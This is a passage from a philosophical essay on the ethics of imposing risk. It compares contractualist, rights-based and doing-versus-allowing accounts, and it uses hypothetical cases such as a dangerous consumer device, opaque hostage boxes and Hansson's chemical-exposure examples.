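Francis gives an example with larger numbers. A lottery will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers, and we can either save those 800 from death or save one Californian called Ted. Each New Yorker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked, so on the ex ante view combined with limited aggregation, their claims are irrelevant next to Ted's and we should save Ted. Francis finds this plainly false, and so do I. Ted's bad luck in being known by name in advance may matter somewhat, but not enough to justify 799 more deaths.

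Francis also doubts Frick's solution. If reasons of well-being can explain why the 800 should win without also implying that headaches outweigh deaths, then those reasons already achieve what limited aggregation was supposed to achieve, and the contractualist part seems unnecessary. Rüger makes the related point that a theory is difficult to test if other principles are brought in whenever it gives the wrong answer. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, is more forgiving. The paradox, named after the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, is the tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John thinks ex ante contractualism fits many such cases and identifies something important, even if it cannot be a complete ethics of risk.

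This matters for judging technologies because nearly everyone a technology kills is a statistical victim until shortly before they die. People who give statistical victims little weight will judge technologies leniently but support generous efforts to rescue people.

### Does aggregation come back in?

Rüger argues that Frick has not avoided aggregation at all. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, and you must choose whether he shoots at one box or at the other 25. The one box is made of ordinary glass, so the person inside would be killed. The other 25 have thicker glass that would stop the bullets, but their occupants would be left slightly and permanently disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her.

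If the boxes are opaque, neither you nor the hostages know who is where, and each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each hostage's expected well-being is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Shooting at the ordinary box is therefore in everyone's interest in advance, so an ex ante contractualist must let the person inside die to spare 25 people a minor injury. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should make this right.

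The result also depends on the number of hostages. If there are *n* hostages, the expected loss to each is 10/*n* if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 0.5(*n* − 1)/*n* if he shoots at the rest. These are equal when *n* is 21. An ex ante contractualist therefore saves the person in the ordinary box when there are fewer than 21 hostages and lets that person die when there are more, although no individual's injury has become any worse. A utilitarian who added up the losses would switch at the same point.

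Frick's subtitle, "How to count the numbers without aggregating", summarizes his answer. More hostages mean better odds for each, so the number affects each person's own prospects, and nobody needs to add up different people's prospects. I think this describes the reasoning correctly. But someone who became a contractualist because they thought minor injuries should never outweigh a death will find little comfort in it.

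### From dust to gas

The ex post view also has a problem with numbers, as a series of cases that Michael Otsuka began and Steuwer extended shows. To stop a comet carrying a deadly pathogen, the US government must either do something that will make Bob Johnson of Florida lose a leg or impose a risk of death on 40 million Californians. In every case below, each Californian's risk of death is 1 in 40 million as far as anyone can tell, and the expected number of deaths is one.

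| Case | How the risk arises | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition, whom nobody can identify | 100% |
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel will kill one Californian at random | 100% |
| Guns | Each Californian has a separate gun overhead with a 1 in 40 million chance of firing | 63% |
| Gas | A gas will almost certainly be harmless, but otherwise it will kill everyone in California | 1 in 40 million |

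Otsuka would sacrifice Bob's leg in Dust and in Wheel. In both cases a real person will die and we merely don't know which one, so he does not think this adds up trivial complaints, as letting football viewers outvote Jones would. Guns should be no different, because the chance that nobody dies is balanced by the chance that several people do.

By the same reasoning, Gas should be no different from Guns. But in Gas no Californian, named or unnamed, faces more than a 1 in 40 million chance of death, so the only way to outweigh Bob's leg is to add up 40 million tiny complaints. Anyone who adds up the Californians' complaints needs to explain why it is wrong to add up the football viewers' complaints. If the ex post contractualist instead permits the gas, then their view also fails to protect statistical victims, which was supposed to be a flaw in the opposing view.

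In another of Steuwer's cases, a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical that gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million chance of death. The chance of at least one death across the state is 63%, so an ex post contractualist would probably forbid the release. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 people, the chance is just over 1%, which may be low enough to permit it. If every county decided for itself, each might be allowed to release the chemical, even though the state would probably be forbidden to expose the same people to the same risk.

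Steuwer's solution is to look at objective chances instead of what anyone knows. The victim in Dust is doomed because the gene has already settled who will die, and so has a full-strength complaint even though nobody can name them. The victim in Wheel is only unlucky, having had a real chance of escaping. In support, Steuwer cites a story about a Pacific air base in the Second World War whose pilots had a 1 in 4 chance of surviving their missions. Sending half of them on one-way flights with extra bombs would have let the other half live, but the base rejected the plan. The writer who told the story could not vouch for it. On Steuwer's view, rejecting the plan would have been right even if the pilots had not known which planes lacked the fuel to return.

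On Steuwer's view, whether the device is permissible depends on how it kills. In version one, it is permissible if the deaths come from random faults, but not if they come from an undetectable allergy that 100 users were born with. Frick and Rüger both think the distinction between objective and merely apparent chance makes no moral difference, and Rüger doubts that objective chances exist. If they don't, every victim is doomed, and Steuwer's view becomes as strict as the ex post one.

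### Two attempts at a middle way

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to keep the ex post view and add to it. Suikkanen thinks the ex ante view gives the wrong answer in a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred laborers are about to work in a field that contains one unexploded mine. You could remove it, but you would catch pneumonia, and whoever hits the mine will suffer an injury ten times as bad as your pneumonia. Each laborer has a 1% chance of being injured, so once discounted by that chance, each one's complaint is a tenth as strong as yours. Ex ante contractualists would therefore let you leave the mine where it is.

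Suikkanen therefore counts harms at full strength and also lets people object to the risks they faced. If someone plays Russian roulette on you and the chamber is empty, you can still complain about the risk. If the gun fires, you can complain about the harm as well. Under Vaccine 2, a child who dies can complain of death and of having faced a small risk of it. Under Vaccine 1, every child can complain of a paralyzed leg and of having faced certain paralysis. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, Vaccine 1 is worse, as it is on Frick's view.

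This may count the same harm twice, since the child under Vaccine 1 objects to the paralysis once because it happens and again because it was certain to happen. Suikkanen also doesn't specify how much weight the risk complaint should get, and notes that different versions of the view can match whatever the right answers turn out to be. This protects the view from counterexamples but also makes it rather uninformative. The view seems least promising for the device. A user who goes without it can complain about losing $150 and about having been certain to lose it, but no sensible weight would make these two complaints together as serious as a death.

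Francis changes limited aggregation instead. Suppose you can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a 1 in 10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will be killed. The second option saves 800 lives on average. On the standard ex ante and ex post views, the New Yorkers' claims are too small to be relevant, so you should save the Texans. Francis thinks a claim against a small risk of death should always be relevant to a claim against certain death, because death is at stake on both sides. The low probability means each claim adds less to the total, but the claim still counts.

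One of Francis's arguments applies to the device. You may drive someone with a broken finger to the hospital, even though the trip puts pedestrians at a tiny risk of death. So a broken finger is relevant when it competes with one person's tiny risk. Now suppose that 99 million people each run such a risk, so that one of them will almost certainly die. An ex post contractualist says that broken fingers no longer count, however many there are. But each person's risk is the same as before, and treating it as a stronger claim because other people share it means no longer considering people one by one. If Francis is right, a benefit of $150 that can compete with one user's risk should still count when ten million users run the same risk. Judging the device then means adding all the claims together, which seems to give the same verdict that aggregationists reached directly.

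### Fried's dilemma

Fried would have expected this. She argues that contractualists who use ex ante complaints end up aggregating under another name, while those who use ex post complaints end up in what John Broome called "moral gridlock", because almost any useful activity will kill somebody if enough people do it for long enough. If that person could veto the activity in advance, driving, flying and building would all have to stop.

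The device shows how close the ex ante view comes to aggregation. Every user would pay $20 a year for the first guard, because removing that risk is worth $40 to them, but would not pay $50 for the second, because removing that risk is worth only $30. Users who consider only their own interests therefore end up with the same guard and the same 60 deaths as the aggregationist.

Contractualists often say that a risk is acceptable if those who impose it take reasonable precautions. Fried asks how they would decide what is reasonable. In her example, a stadium would give spectators $10 million of enjoyment a year. Building it would kill four passersby if the builders spent $1 million on safety, two if they spent $10 million, and one if they spent $50 billion. No amount would prevent every death. Presumably nobody would insist on spending $50 billion. But a contractualist who requires the builders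 to spend $10 million and not $50 billion seems to be comparing the cost of each further precaution with the lives it saves, as a cost-benefit analyst does.

She also sees little reason to treat certain harms and known victims differently. Giving ten million people a vaccine with a one in a million risk of death can also be described as running a program that will kill about ten of them. And in practice no harm is completely certain, since even a loaded gun may misfire. If contractualism applied only to certain harms and aggregation to uncertain ones, aggregation would cover nearly everything that governments regulate.

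I think the dilemma succeeds against the strict ex post view, because nobody has shown how to let the unlucky person veto the device without also letting an unlucky person veto the ambulance. It is less complete against the ex ante view. As Fried acknowledges, comparing people one by one gives different answers from adding up when a risk falls unequally. Her example is a group of Amish farmers who live under a flight path and get almost nothing from air travel.

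The same comparison applies to version two of the device. The 50 bystander deaths might fall among 10 million people, each bearing a 1 in 200,000 risk worth $50 a year. Each user gains $100 after subtracting his or her own risk. A user would therefore lose more from a ban than a bystander loses from the device, so comparing individuals makes the device permissible. But if the same 50 deaths fall among one million people who live near the factory, each bears a risk worth $500, and the device is impermissible. The verdict changes at five million bystanders. An aggregationist finds a net benefit of $500 million in both cases and rates them equally.

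Fried doubts that contractualists will hold to this when a ban would mean giving up a lot. Most large projects concentrate their burdens on some group, and if every such group had a veto, gridlock would return. Scanlon himself would not ban air travel to protect people on the ground. Compensating those who bear more than their share may be part of the answer, though it raises questions about rights. Contractualists can still say that a concentrated risk needs a stronger justification than a thinly spread one that causes the same number of deaths, and that the decomposition test protects people once their fate is known. When they do permit a risk, they can also justify it to each person who bears it as having been a good bet for that person. Fried grants that a different rationale for the same policy is worth something, although it was not her subject.

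The contractualist objection to aggregation also counts against judging technologies by a bare harm count, because both methods leave out who bears the risk and who gains from it. Technology A has by far the highest harm count in the first table. But if its billion users all face the same odds, none of them has an ex ante complaint, because each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying because of it and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being alive because of it. A factory that killed one person a year, always from the same village of 500 people who got nothing from it, would have a harm count of one, but the villagers would have a very strong complaint.

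## Rights against being put at risk

The villagers could also object that the factory's owner has no right to kill them, however much the customers gain. They would be appealing to their own rights, without comparing their losses with anyone else's. A right limits what other people may do to someone, even when doing it would help others more than it would hurt that person. Anyone who acts against a right therefore needs a better justification than a net benefit.

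Such limits can lead to more deaths. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. If the manager sends in the only qualified repairman, the repairman has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. If the manager releases the gas outdoors, 10,000 neighbors each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so about ten of them will die. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Critics can reply that the neighbors have rights too, and that the manager would be acting against 10,000 of them by releasing the gas. The case looks different if the repairman knows the odds and volunteers, even though the expected number of deaths stays the same.

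### Infringing and violating

Suppose you own plenty of a drug and are away on vacation when a neighbor suddenly needs a little of it to survive. Your neighbor may take it but will owe you for it afterwards. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, uses this case to explain the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a right. The neighbor *infringed* your right by acting against it, but was justified in doing so. An infringement without a justification is a *violation*. People who think rights are absolute could say instead that your right to the drug never covered emergencies, but then they need to explain why your neighbor owes you anything.

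Under Thomson's test for a justified infringement, the good it does must sufficiently outweigh the burden on the right-holder. Your neighbor may not take the drug for fun, or if you need it to stay alive yourself. McCarthy does not specify how much good is sufficient, but he says it must be more than the burden, probably much more, and that some burdens may be too great for any amount of good to justify. He adds that perhaps at least one person must gain more than the right-holder loses, in which case no number of headaches could outweigh a death.

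### Can a risk wrong someone who is never hurt?

Most people whom the device endangers will come to no harm, so it matters whether the risk itself infringes a right. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a risk of harm must be before imposing it stops violating anyone's rights. He saw no natural place to draw the line. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates a right. Since that tradition sets no minimum size for harms that are certain to happen, it would be odd for it to set a minimum probability.

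Nozick considered both forbidding risky acts and allowing them if compensation is paid. His main example is people who would rather enforce their own rights than join the protection agency that serves everyone around them. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he thought the agency could forbid this because of the danger and fear it creates, but would then have to compensate the people it stopped. So even a justified ban on a risky act can require compensation for the people it restricts.

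Thomson doubted that there is a right against risk as such. If driving past a woman gives her a 1 in 10 million chance of being killed, it seems excessive to say that the driver has infringed her rights, and people rarely owe compensation for risks that caused no harm. In "Imposing Risks" she also suggested, without endorsing the idea, that it is hard to see what is wrong with judging whether an act was permissible by its actual results. Hansson illustrates the difficulty with an engineer who lets a heavy transport cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. If only results matter, the engineer acted rightly, but nobody could have used that fact in deciding whether to reinforce the bridge.

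The legal philosopher John Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that imposing a risk can wrong people who are never hurt, because it reduces their autonomy. He compares it to setting a trap. Someone who never steps on the trap or learns of it has still lost the option of walking there safely. Oberdiek accepts that not every risk reduces autonomy, since a trap in a remote forest doesn't limit the options of a person who spends every day in the city.

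In a review of Oberdiek's later book for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Kenneth Simons replies with the case of a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any moment, whatever the patient does, so it makes no particular choice less safe. The legal scholar Anthony Sebok had similarly objected in Jotwell that some risks make a bad outcome more likely without reducing the number of choices people have. Both objections are convincing criticisms of Oberdiek's explanation, but they do not show that pure risk is harmless. The patient would have a serious grievance against the surgeon even if the bleeding never happened.

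McCarthy defends a right against risk more directly. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability, so a 1 in 100 chance of a 100-unit harm is as bad as a certain 1-unit harm. Under Thomson's test, a greater burden then needs a stronger justification. An ordinary drive imposes so little risk that the driver's convenience can justify it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as a badly injured passenger, and in normal circumstances nothing justifies exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

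An example that Nozick and Thomson both discussed seems to count against this scale. A man enjoys a drive in the country every Sunday, which gives someone who lives by the road a one in a million chance of death. He would get equal pleasure from playing Russian roulette on that person with a million-chambered gun. The risk and the benefit are the same, but many people would allow only the drive. McCarthy suggests that intentions also matter, since the driver only foresees the danger while the man with the gun intends it.

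### The paralysis objection

If every small risk infringes a right and nobody may ever infringe a right, driving, flying, and nearly everything else people do near one another are forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that such a strict right would make human society impossible. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways rights theorists could avoid this result. They could set a threshold below which a risk violates no right, or they could deny that rights are absolute and hold that every infringement creates a duty to compensate.

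Thresholds are the simpler solution, but they work badly when many people share a risk. In one of McCarthy's cases, Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbor faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a 1 in a million risk. Using the river would cause one expected death, 100,000 times as many as using the pond. But if rights protect people only from risks of at least 1 in 100,000, Smith infringes a right by using the pond and none by using the river.

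The same threshold would permit the device in version two if its 50 annual bystander deaths were spread among 10 million people, since each person's risk would be 1 in 200,000 a year. If twenty manufacturers each sold one such device, each bystander's risk would rise to 1 in 10,000 a year and a thousand bystanders would die annually, without any manufacturer exceeding the threshold.

Thresholds are also hard to enforce. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed thresholds for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. But epidemiological studies can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is about 10% or more. For a disease that already kills 1 in 10 people, an added lifetime risk as high as 1 in 100 may therefore go unnoticed.

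Consent explains much about which risks are permissible that a threshold cannot. Doctors may expose a volunteer to radiation in an experiment, but not a passerby, because the volunteer has waived the right against being put at risk. But requiring actual consent from everyone would bring back the paralysis, because any resident of a town could veto everyone else's driving or coal fires. McCarthy says that people who impose a risk should seek consent unless doing so would be unduly difficult, as it usually is when the risk is small and spread over thousands of strangers. If they do not get consent, the benefits must be large enough to justify infringing the right.

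Another possibility is *hypothetical consent*, meaning what people would agree to in some suitable imaginary situation. But the answer depends on how the imaginary people make decisions. Harsanyi's observer maximizes expected utility and would accept the device as long as its net benefit is positive. John Rawls, whose theory of justice also uses an imaginary choice, thought that the choosers would make the worst position as good as possible. If being killed by the device counts as a position, they would ban it. Hansson points out that if everyone agrees only because everyone uses the same decision rule, the rule determines the outcome and the agreement adds nothing. It is also unclear why a hypothetical agreement should bind a bystander who was never asked.

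### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks what could override it. A greater benefit to somebody else is not enough, since that standard would let some people exploit others. Requiring a greater benefit to the person exposed would be too strict, because you could then stop a stranger from driving a car that does you no good. But if you and the stranger each accept the risk from the other's car in exchange for being able to drive, you are both better off.

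People can also exchange different kinds of risk. You may live near a factory whose products you never use, while someone far away lives near the factory that makes what you use. A system of such exchanges can benefit everyone and still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the other class lives in safety and takes most of the gains. He therefore proposes that people may expose someone to a risk only if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits that person.

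Suppose again that the device exposes each of 10 million bystanders to a 1 in 200,000 risk of death, valued at $50 a year, and gives them nothing in return. On its own, the device fails Hansson's test. Now suppose that the bystanders have a different device, which brings each of them $150 a year and kills 50 of them and 50 of the first device's users. Everyone then gains $150 and bears two risks valued at $50 each, one from each device. This leaves each person $50 ahead, in the same position as a user in version one.

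This answers the paralysis objection better than a threshold does, because it explains why people may impose some risks on one another instead of declaring those risks too small to matter. It also gives Fried's Amish farmers under the flight path a definite complaint. According to Simons, Oberdiek replies that such farmers also take part in activities with a similar balance of risk and benefit, even if they reject modern transportation. Simons suspects that this reply allows different people's interests to be added together, which Oberdiek rejects elsewhere.

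Hansson calls his criterion preliminary, and it leaves open what "advantage" is measured against, how equal the shares must be to count as equitable, and what has to pass the test. If the test applies to the whole system, a bystander who gains $10,000 a year from other people's technologies might seem to have no complaint about the device, even if its manufacturer left out the $20 guard. An equitable system should presumably also require reasonable precautions, but that takes a further argument.

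### Fifty users and fifty bystanders

In version two the device kills 50 users and 50 bystanders, who lose about as many years of life as each other if their ages are similar. But the users bought the device, and if they knew the odds, they waived their right against that risk. They also received $150 a year for bearing a risk worth $50. The bystanders did not agree to the risk and received nothing, so they have a stronger claim that the manufacturer should reduce the danger beforehand and help their families afterwards.

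How much stronger depends on what "sufficiently outweighs" means. After subtracting their own risk, the users gain $1 billion a year in total, and the risk to bystanders is worth $500 million. The good is therefore twice the burden. An aggregationist would be satisfied with anything above one, but a rights theorist who requires three times the burden would forbid version two. With a statistical life valued at $14.2 million, as at the US Department of Transportation, the good is only about 1.1 times the burden. Version one raises no such problem, since everyone who bears the risk has accepted it. (This calculation adds up the burdens on different bystanders, which McCarthy thinks a theory of rights should provisionally allow, partly because of the river case.)

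A stricter standard for bystanders also changes which precautions the manufacturer must take. Suppose that the first guard saves 20 users and 20 bystanders, so that 30 of each still die, and that a second guard, at $500 million, would save the remaining 30 bystanders. An aggregationist would reject the second guard because it costs more than the $300 million burden it would remove. But the bystanders never agreed to that burden, and leaving out the guard saves the manufacturer only about 1.7 times as much as the burden it imposes on them, so anyone who requires a ratio of two would insist on the guard.

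The users' consent weakens their claims only to the extent that it was real. Children did not give real consent, and neither did buyers from whom the manufacturer hid the risk. Someone who would lose a job by refusing to use the device has consented under pressure, so that consent counts for less.

McCarthy thinks rights also explain why force is sometimes appropriate. People should not be rude, but nobody may use force to prevent rudeness. People may, however, use proportionate force to stop someone from unjustifiably putting others at risk, and governments may punish to prevent it. On this view, if a version of the device fails the test, the bystanders have a reason to wish it did not exist and can also demand that the state stop its use.

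### What compensation can repair

Even if the device is justified, it infringes the bystanders' rights, and the manufacturer still owes them something. Oberdiek rejects the distinction between infringing and violating rights, so he would have to explain this obligation another way. He may be able to, since Simons notes that strict liability can require people to pay for harm even when they were entitled to act as they did.

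It is less obvious when the payment should be made and what it should cover. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses an Amish farmer called Jeb, who loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. In his example, ten million people live under flight paths and get no benefit from flying, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person who is hurt, which is assumed to make up for the injury fully, or they could pay everyone 50 cents in advance and nothing later. Each plan costs $5 million on average and is worth 50 cents to each person beforehand.

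Ex ante contractualism takes into account only people's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt, so it gives a risk-neutral person no reason to prefer the first plan. If the advance payment rose to a dollar, the second plan would be preferable under this theory. Jeb would then have only a dollar when he was injured in his field, and nobody would owe him more. Endörfer calls this the *callousness objection*.

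An ex ante contractualist might say that everyone has a duty to help Jeb anyway. Endörfer replies that if this duty covers only a trip to the hospital, it still leaves Jeb much worse off than he needed to be. If it is worth as much as the $500,000, ex post contractualists can also rely on it to permit flying, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, which is that it is less restrictive.

Another reply is that people dislike risk and would prefer the larger payment if they were injured. Endörfer answers that a high enough advance payment, such as $10,000, would change their minds. That would raise the plan's cost from $5 million to $100 billion, which is hardly realistic. But most people would probably accept far less to give up protection against a one-in-a-million risk, so the reply does not defeat the objection.

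McCarthy's theory may be open to the same objection, although it is a theory of rights. He thinks guaranteeing people payment if they are injured compensates them as well as paying them directly for the risk. He prefers the guarantee mainly because it is easier to carry out. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, it requires only one payment for every 10,000 direct ones, and nobody has to calculate the probability. If computers made direct payments almost free to administer, most of these reasons would disappear, and Jeb might again be left with only his 50 cents. To avoid this, a rights theorist could give Jeb a right against being injured as well as a right against the risk. McCarthy rejects such a separate right, partly because Jeb could then demand compensation twice, but a theory could presumably count the first payment toward the second.

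Paying afterwards also requires knowing whom to pay. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which causes five extra cases of cancer among 1,000 exposed people. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so all five victims are known. The second raises leukemia cases from 10 to 15, and nobody can tell which five it caused. The third raises lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, which looks like ordinary variation. A company could pay each of the 15 leukemia patients a third of full compensation, but the third chemical's victims would probably get nothing, because nobody would know it had caused any cancer.

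Nozick defined full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than they would have been without the harmful act, and no payment can do this for a bystander who has died. A payment can support the family, and paying every bystander $50 a year can make the risk a fair bet in advance, but 50 of them still die each year. Endörfer accepts the consequence for Jeb. Even an ex post contractualist can permit flying if people who lose arms are fully compensated. But if the debris kills people who gain nothing from flying, and nobody would suffer a comparable loss without air travel, then planes perhaps should not fly over their homes. By that standard, version two of the device is impermissible.

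Even when full compensation is possible, people are not entitled to do as they like and pay afterwards. Endörfer's example is a person who aims a six-chambered gun with five bullets at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger and pays all the medical bills. Nozick worried that people would live in fear if others could injure them for a fee. He also worried about who keeps the profit. If the users pay the bystanders $500 million, the bystanders are no better off than before and the users keep the entire $500 million surplus, whereas in a voluntary deal the bystanders could have asked for a share.

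### Who, by whom and on what terms

The harm count is 100 deaths a year in both versions of the device. A rights theorist also wants to know who died, who put them in danger, and whether they had agreed to the risk or received a fair return for it. The answers can reverse a ranking based on harm counts. Russian roulette with a million-chambered gun will almost certainly kill no one, but it is still wrong. A dangerous sport may kill dozens of well-informed adults each year without infringing anyone's rights.

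Even when a technology infringes rights, the number of people harmed still matters. If one device kills 50 unconsenting bystanders a year and another kills 500, both infringe the same kind of right under the same conditions, but the second is worse because it kills ten times as many people.

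## Causing harm, allowing it and supplying the means

If the device explodes in the street, its manufacturer has clearly put bystanders in danger. If an owner throws it at someone, the manufacturer's part in the injury is less clear. If people die because the manufacturer never sold the device in their town, many would say that it did nothing to them. On the fourth position, the manufacturer needs a better justification in some of these cases than in others, even when the same number of people die.

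### Driving past and driving over

The philosopher Philippa Foot compared two rescues. In the first, you are hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide and have no time to stop for one person in danger elsewhere. In the second, the only quick way to the five is a narrow path, and you would have to drive over someone who cannot get out of the way. Five people live and one dies in both cases, but most people would permit the first rescue and forbid the second. The *doctrine of doing and allowing* explains this by holding that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm.

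That doctrine alone does not justify a ban on the second rescue, because driving over the one person also does some good. The ban also requires a *harm-benefit asymmetry*, under which reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them by the same amount. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, credit Shelly Kagan with noticing this requirement.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Foot counted starting or continuing the sequence of events that ends in the harm as doing harm, and removing an obstacle to that sequence or failing to stop it as allowing harm. Warren Quinn asked whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or a failure to act. Both thought rights against interference are stronger than rights to help.

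Quinn also tried to explain why causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his refusal would never make a difference, and his body would be "not in any interesting moral sense his". Quinn's claim was about what it takes to justify a harm, so he could accept that letting someone die without justification is sometimes as bad as killing them. In a well-known case from James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin in the bath, and another, who had planned to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning and watches. Neither man has any justification, so Quinn could accept that the second acts as badly as the first.

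Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had shown only that people need some protected rights over their bodies. His argument would allow a morality that gave priority only to rights over the upper half of the body. Fiona Woollard's defense tries to fill this gap with the idea of *imposition*, or intruding on what belongs to someone else. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard illustrates it with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he gets to a hospital. If a boulder blocks the road and Bob pushes it down a slope onto Victor, he imposes on Victor's body. If the boulder is already rolling toward Victor, and Bob could stop it only by parking his car in its path, a duty to do so would impose on Bob. Woollard argues that nothing can belong to us unless we are protected from both kinds of imposition, which requires a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it.

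Woollard's account therefore has to say when a person's behavior reaches the victim. When Bob pushes the boulder and it rolls into Victor, a complete chain of events connects the push to Victor. In the other case, Bob's only connection to the death is that his car was absent. A review of Woollard's book, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), argues that her way of tracing such chains misses some clear cases of doing harm. This objection is a problem for her definition but does not affect the argument about imposition.

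### Bennett and Kagan

Jonathan Bennett thought the distinction between doing and allowing harm was real but had no moral importance in itself. On his analysis, you do harm if most of the ways you could have behaved would have avoided it, and you allow harm if most of them would not. Most of the things you might do would leave a slug alive, so if you pour salt on it, you kill it. If a car is about to run it over, most of the things you might do would not save it, so if you leave it there, you let it die. It is hard to see why the number of alternatives should matter morally. Bennett suggested that people condemn killing more because it is usually easier to avoid, and that killing is no worse than letting die when the two are equally hard to avoid.

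Quinn replied with the case of Henry, who is in a sealed room. Unless Henry moves, dust will settle on a circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so Bennett's analysis implies that Henry does harm by keeping still. Most people would say that he allows it. They would also think it permissible for him to keep still if he were holding a net that was about to catch five falling people.

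Kagan argued against defining allowed harm as harm that would have happened without you. In one counterexample, a new king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have taken the throne and lived, so the definition implies that the king did the harm, yet he only let his brother die. Asking what would have happened if the king had acted differently is no better, because anyone who lets a person die could have acted differently. Kagan and Bennett both concluded that no account could match people's judgments about cases and also pick out something that matters.

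Woollard's account is a fairly good answer to the second half of this challenge, since most people do care who has authority over their bodies. Critics can still object, as *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* does, that these distinctions don't matter in the right way to the people who stand to be harmed. Frances Kamm's work suggests an answer, which is that someone you let die loses only the life they would have had through your help, while someone you kill loses a life they had independently of you and have a stronger claim to.

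### Aiming at a death and expecting one

The *doctrine of double effect* is a separate principle, which holds that harm is harder to justify when someone intends it, as a goal or a means to one, than when they foresee it as a side effect. A driver who swerves to avoid a crowd and hits one pedestrian does harm without intending it. An heir who watches a child drown to inherit a fortune allows harm and intends it.

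If a manufacturer sells the device knowing that some units will burst, it causes deaths it does not intend, since its profits would be the same or higher if nobody died. If it kept the device out of a rebellious province so that people there would die, it would be allowing deaths that it intends.

The doctrine of double effect has limits as a rule for manufacturers. The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) points out that even the doctrine's supporters should agree that side effects can make an act wrong if they outweigh the expected benefits. But the doctrine alone does not seem to forbid driving over one person on the way to rescuing five, since the death is not a means to the rescue. The manufacturer of a device that bursts is much like that driver, so most of the case against the manufacturer has to rest on the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

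### Nets, respirators and products

Manufacturers often don't fit either side of the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. They act, but someone else's action comes between theirs and any death that results. The closest cases in the literature involve removing a barrier. In one, a man is falling from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, and his enemy takes the net away. In another, a doctor takes one patient off a respirator to save five others. Both remove something that would have kept a person alive, but the enemy seems to kill the man, while the doctor seems to let the patient die.

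Jeff McMahan's solution is that withdrawing protection counts as allowing harm only if you provided the protection yourself and it either needs more from you to keep working or has not yet begun to work. This applies fairly directly to products. If the manufacturer employs staff to watch for overheating devices and then closes that office, it stops helping. If it sends out an update that disables a working guard in devices people already own, it is more like the enemy who removes the net.

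Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat *enabling* harm as a third category, alongside doing and allowing it. They think people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. In their cases, someone enables harm by removing a barrier to it, while a manufacturer usually enables harm by supplying the means. The two are similar, however. As Jonathan Schaffer observed, pulling the trigger of many guns fires the bullet by removing a barrier, and nobody thinks this makes shooting someone a way of letting them die.

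### What the owner's choice changes

When an owner freely decides to kill someone with the device, the owner does the killing. Quinn suggested that the doctrine might not cover harms that are remote from our actions and more directly due to someone else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen counter with the case of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them to murder civilians. They think the trader should refuse, and that one can do harm, in the morally relevant sense, through another person's free choices. Foot held that having someone killed is not strictly killing them but "seems just the same morally speaking".

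The example shows that a buyer's free choice does not always excuse the seller, though it may sometimes do so. The dictator will use nearly all the weapons for murder, whereas a kitchen knife is very unlikely to hurt anyone. Four facts about a product seem to explain most of the difference between these cases.

Unruh (2020) proposes in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* that the constraint against doing harm covers a harm if it was reasonably foreseeable or followed directly from the act. A woman whose son grows up to be a poisoner has not harmed his victims. But a harm can be foreseeable even if nobody knows who will suffer it. Someone who knows only that a chemical will eventually turn poisonous has a strong reason not to pour it into a well. Similarly, if 1 in 100,000 owners uses the device to kill somebody each year and there are 10 million owners, the manufacturer can expect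 about 100 murders next year, even though it cannot tell which owners will commit them.

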